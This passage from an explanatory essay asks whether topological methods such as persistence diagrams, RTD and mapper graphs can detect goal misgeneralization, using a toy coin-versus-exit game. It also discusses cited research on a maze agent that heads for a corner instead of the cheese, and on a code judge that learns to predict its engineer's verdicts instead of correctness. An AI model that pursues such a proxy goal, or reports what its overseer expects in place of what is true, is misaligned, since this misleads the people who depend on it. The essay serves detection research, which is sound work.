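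Suppose a researcher runs both models on all four levels. Each model places two levels at 0 and two at 1, so two clusters die at distance 0, one dies at distance 1, and there are no loops. The two persistence diagrams are still the same. A third model, with one unit for the coin and another for the exit, would place the four levels at the corners of the unit square. Three clusters would then die at distance 1, and there would be a loop. So the diagram shows how many distinctions a model represents, but not which ones.

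Knowing how many distinctions a model represents doesn't help much in identifying its goal. The coin model, which has the intended goal, represents only one distinction, and so does the exit model. Counting distinctions also requires levels B and C. On A and D alone, the two-feature model differs from the others only in the distance between its two points, which is √2 instead of 1, and a one-feature model with larger weights could produce the same distance.

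The coin model has a weight of 1 on the coin and 0 on the exit, and the exit model has the reverse. But neural persistence sorts the weights by size and doesn't account for which input each one belongs to, so it has the same value for both models.

In real networks, a coin and an exit would rarely produce identical activations, because they consist of different pixels. But a real network could plausibly represent mostly one of two redundant features. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained image classifiers on pairs of features that each predicted the label perfectly. One feature was always much easier to read from the trained network than the other. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The harder feature was sometimes less readable than in an untrained network.

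### What a diagram discards

The toy models share a diagram because persistent homology discards information, and not only the names of the points. *Inverse Problems in Topological Persistence* (Oudot and Solomon, 2018) surveys what can and can't be recovered from a diagram. Rotating or moving a point cloud leaves its diagram unchanged, and so do some changes to its shape. Suppose three points are joined by two sides of length 1 that meet at any angle between 90 and 180 degrees. The points merge into one cluster at distance 1. The third side is longer, and the triangle fills in as soon as that side appears, so no loop forms. A right-angled corner and a straight line therefore have the same diagram. *Fibers of point cloud persistence* (2024) uses the same reasoning to show that typical three-point clouds can't be identified from their diagrams, even among nearby clouds.

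Oudot and Solomon also describe the persistent homology transform, which computes a diagram for every direction through a shape. Together, these diagrams completely determine the shape. This wouldn't help in the toy case, because the coin model and the exit model produce the same points, 0 and 1, and even a perfect description of the shape would leave out which level each point represents.

### Keeping track of which input is which

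Researchers can avoid this problem by running two models on the same inputs and keeping the inputs' labels. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, makes a table of the distances between every pair of inputs in each model, then compares the tables. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) proposes a version that gives more weight to topology than to exact distances.

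*Representation Topology Divergence* (Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces a measure, RTD, that also uses paired inputs. RTD builds a combined graph in which the distance between two inputs is the smaller of their distances in the two models. It then measures how much longer features such as separate clusters last in one model than in the combined graph. The usual score averages the results for the two models.

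*RTD-Lite* (Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified version for clusters that is easy to calculate by hand. It is the total length of one model's minimum spanning tree minus that of the combined graph's.

| Pair of levels | Distance in coin model | Distance in exit model | Smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C and D | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
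| B and D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each model's tree has length 1, since two edges have length 0 and one has length 1. In the combined graph, edges of length 0 connect all four levels, so its tree has length 0. The divergence is 1 − 0 = 1 in both directions, so the method correctly distinguishes the models. On the training levels, the only pair is A and D, and the divergence is 1 − 1 = 0. Keeping the labels therefore distinguishes the models only if the researcher has levels on which the two features differ.

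The models can be told apart here mostly because of the labels. Representational similarity analysis separates them without any topology, since the rank correlation between the two columns of distances is −0.5 and would be 1 for identical models.

A divergence of 1 also doesn't show which model follows the coin. A researcher could find out by comparing each model with a reference table in which two levels are 0 apart if the coin is in the same position in both, and 1 apart otherwise. The coin model would have a divergence of 0 from this table, and the exit model would have a divergence of 1. But to make the table, the researcher must already suspect that the coin's position matters.

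*Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (Wang and Hu, 2026) identifies two weaknesses of RTD. Its scores have no upper limit and depend on the number of inputs and the scale of the distances, so scores from different studies are hard to compare. A few pairs of inputs can also account for much of the total. The paper's alternative measure compares the order in which clusters merge and gives a score between −1 and 1. But for goals, sensitivity to a few pairs could be an advantage. Two agents might treat almost every situation alike and differ only in the rare cases that matter, and RTD's longest bars would point to those cases.

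Ballester and colleagues report that RTD between trained models correlated well with how often the models' predictions disagreed, although they call for more experiments. But anyone who can run two models on the same inputs can count their disagreements directly.

Mapper graphs offer a more visual comparison. The mapper method groups points into overlapping intervals of some quantity, such as the size of their activations. It clusters the points within each interval, draws each cluster as a node, and joins nodes that share points. *TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) builds a mapper graph for each of two models from the same inputs, then links nodes across the two graphs if they share inputs.

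In the toy case, one of the coin model's nodes contains levels A and B, and the other contains C and D. One of the exit model's nodes contains A and C, and the other contains B and D. Both graphs consist of two separate nodes, but each node in one graph shares a level with both nodes in the other. If the models represented the same feature, each node would have exactly one counterpart. Yan and colleagues designed the tool for exploring models by eye and evaluated it through case studies and expert feedback, so they didn't test whether these differences in grouping predict behaviour.

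### Representing both features and acting on one

Telling goals apart is harder when a network represents both features but acts on only one. Suppose two agents have the two-unit layer that places the levels at the corners of a square. One agent walks to the side given by its coin unit, and the other to the side given by its exit unit. Their activations in this layer are identical on all four levels, so even a comparison that keeps the labels gives a divergence of zero. The goals differ only in how later parts of the network use these activations.

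*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) found something similar in an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When it was placed elsewhere after training, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead. Yet several network channels tracked the cheese's location, so finding a representation of the cheese didn't show that the agent would pursue it. The paper concludes that the agent has several goals that depend on context.

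The size of a feature's representation can also mislead. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The network reported both perfectly on new data, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in activations and the hard one for only about 5%.

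If the coin and exit units differed by the same ratio, the square would become a rectangle with sides of 1 and 0.32. The loop would last from 1 to 1.05, so its lifetime would fall from 0.41 to 0.05, and a practitioner might dismiss it as noise. This model's RTD-Lite score, averaged over both directions, would be about 0.3 against the coin model and about 1.0 against the exit model. Both scores would be the same even if the model always walked to the exit.

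Lampinen and colleagues report the same kind of error in real comparisons. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Sometimes, networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks. These comparisons used representational similarity analysis, but any distance-based topological method would start from the same distances.

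A researcher can find out which feature an agent acts on by changing the activations for one feature and seeing whether the agent's choice changes. A topological summary of the activations can't replace this causal test, but it could suggest which activations to change.

### When training leaves the goal open

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of cases like the toy example. Its main subject is how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe.

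They define a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. The second goal diverges substantially from the first if, under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly on the first. In the toy game, reaching the coin and reaching the exit meet both conditions. Walking to the side with both objects is optimal for both goals in training, but on levels B and C an agent that reaches the exit never gets the coin.

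According to their lemma, if the environment is ambiguous in this way and training doesn't favour any of the agents that are fully capable on the training distributions over the others, it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because an agent that always pursues the second goal is also optimal in training. The lemma doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such an agent. In practice, training often favours some features over others, as Brown and Young found with the shapes and colours in their mazes.

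Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to an AI system that judges whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels all the training examples correctly. The system could learn to identify correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. These two policies differ only on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice. They prove that training may still produce the second policy. If the engineer instead makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system learns to imitate the engineer.

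These theorems apply to training that depends only on an agent's behaviour, so they don't rule out using internal measurements. A developer could train many models and reject some based on their activations or weights, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability methods as a possible source of training feedback. But this can work only if the measurement differs between the candidates. In the toy case, the candidates' activations on the training levels are the same, and a measurement of their weights differs only if it records which input each connection comes from.

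### Levels that separate the goals

Another way to tell the two goals apart, without looking inside the model, is to find levels where they call for different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines a non-distinguishing level, such as A or D, as one where every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. On a distinguishing level, such as B or C, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount.

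Suppose reaching the coin earns a reward of 1, and 2% of the training levels are B or C. An agent that always goes to the exit then loses an average of 0.02 per level. If training can end with any agent within 0.05 of the best possible average, it may end with this one. If 90% of the levels after deployment are B or C, the agent loses an average of 0.9 per level.

Minimax-regret training minimizes the largest shortfall. It would rule out this agent because an adversary would give it only levels B and C, where it loses 1. The paper proves that any agent within 0.05 of the best score on this objective loses at most 0.05 on any mix of the available levels.

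Nobody needs to know the proxy goal in advance to use this method, but training must be able to include distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, and the reward on those levels must be reliable. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, the guarantee doesn't protect against failures on new levels, and the paper says other assumptions may be needed.

Label-preserving topology could help find distinguishing levels. A researcher could run several trained models on many candidate levels and look for pairs of levels that some models represent as similar and others as different. This requires no rewards for the new levels. In the toy case, it would pick out B and C, but comparing which way the models walk would also pick them out and is simpler. Topology would add something only if it found levels that the models represent differently while acting alike.

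### Does internal structure determine generalization?

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make the most general argument for examining a model's internal structure. In *You Are What You Eat*, they argue that patterns in the training data shape this structure, and that the structure determines how the model behaves on new data. If so, understanding it might reveal differences that tests on familiar data miss.

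To explain how data can favour one structure over another, they use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models in which many settings of the weights fit equally well. A quantity called the local learning coefficient measures how complex a solution is, and simple solutions in broad basins have low values. If solution u has a higher loss than solution v but a lower coefficient, the theory prefers u as long as, approximately,

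n / log n < (λ(v) − λ(u)) / (ℓ(u) − ℓ(v)),

where n is the number of training examples, λ is the coefficient and ℓ is the average loss. For example, if v's coefficient is higher by 20 and u's loss is higher by 0.01, the right-hand side is 2,000. The simpler solution then wins until there are about 20,000 examples. Training could therefore settle on a simple but unintended solution even when the data, in unlimited supply, would favour the intended one.

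This theory describes Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to each setting of the weights and updates it using the data. Ordinary training works differently, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers showed a similar pattern, first approaching a simple solution and later moving to a more complex one. In that experiment, however, the simple solution generalized and the complex one had memorized its training tasks, so a low coefficient is not in itself a warning sign.

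The toy case agrees with the claim that structure determines behaviour, because the two models have different weights and make different choices on B and C. It also shows why that structure can be hard to detect. Suppose the single unit computes w₁ × coin + w₂ × exit, and training teaches it to output the side that both objects are on. The loss on level A is always zero, and the loss on level D is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². The coin model, with weights (1, 0), and the exit model, with weights (0, 1), therefore both have zero loss, as does every other point on the straight line between them.

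There is thus no loss barrier between the two models, and nothing computed from the training loss alone can distinguish them. The loss surface has the same shape around each, so their local learning coefficients are equal, and persistent homology of the surface shows one connected valley that contains both.

But the toy case is close to the worst case, because the coin and the exit are equally easy to represent and agree perfectly in training. If coins were harder to recognize than exits, the two solutions could have different coefficients. Some real models also show differences on familiar data that the toy models don't. Barriers separated copies of BERT that had learned different rules, even in training loss, and attention patterns on familiar strings partly predicted which bracket rule a transformer had learned. These results support Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, although neither used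 persistent homology. They suggest that whether structure on familiar data reveals a rule depends on how differently the network has to compute the alternatives.

### Maps of features

Carlsson and his co-authors make a more practical case for topology in *Topological data analysis and mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They start from sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activations into many features, each active on only a few inputs. Autoencoders don't show how these features are related. The post argues that the geometry and topology of the set of features can help people organize and interpret them.

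Its clearest example comes from the image classifier VGG16. When the team applied a variant of mapper to the weights in each of the first two layers, the resulting graph was a circle. The units around the circle detected gradual changes from light to dark in different directions. For the language model GPT-2-small, the team made a graph of features based on their similarity. One part ran from features for loose relationships, such as "associated with", to features for more explicit ones, such as "connect" and "belong".

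These maps avoid one problem with persistence diagrams because each node lists the words that activate its features. The lists can help correct mistaken explanations of features. For example, a comment on the post describes a large group of features that respond to the previous token, most of which a language model had explained incorrectly. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) also uses a form of mapper, on the grounds that flattening thousands of dimensions into two can separate similar features and group unrelated ones.

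In the toy case, however, a feature's label would be only as reliable as the inputs used to choose it. On the training levels, the coin model's feature is active on level D and inactive on level A. "The coin is on the right" and "the exit is on the right" fit this pattern equally well, and someone looking for coins would probably choose the first. The same reasoning would wrongly give the exit model's feature the same label. Testing on levels B and C would expose the error, but on those levels the researcher could also see which way the agent walks.

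A later post, *Feature geometry topology and holonomy in wide data*, addresses the related problem of whether a family of features keeps the same meaning in different contexts. It proposes measuring holonomy, which indicates whether local descriptions of the features fit together into one consistent description. A feature that means "coin" in some contexts and "exit" in others would be a useful warning about an agent's goal, but detecting the change would require data that includes contexts where the coin and the exit are apart.
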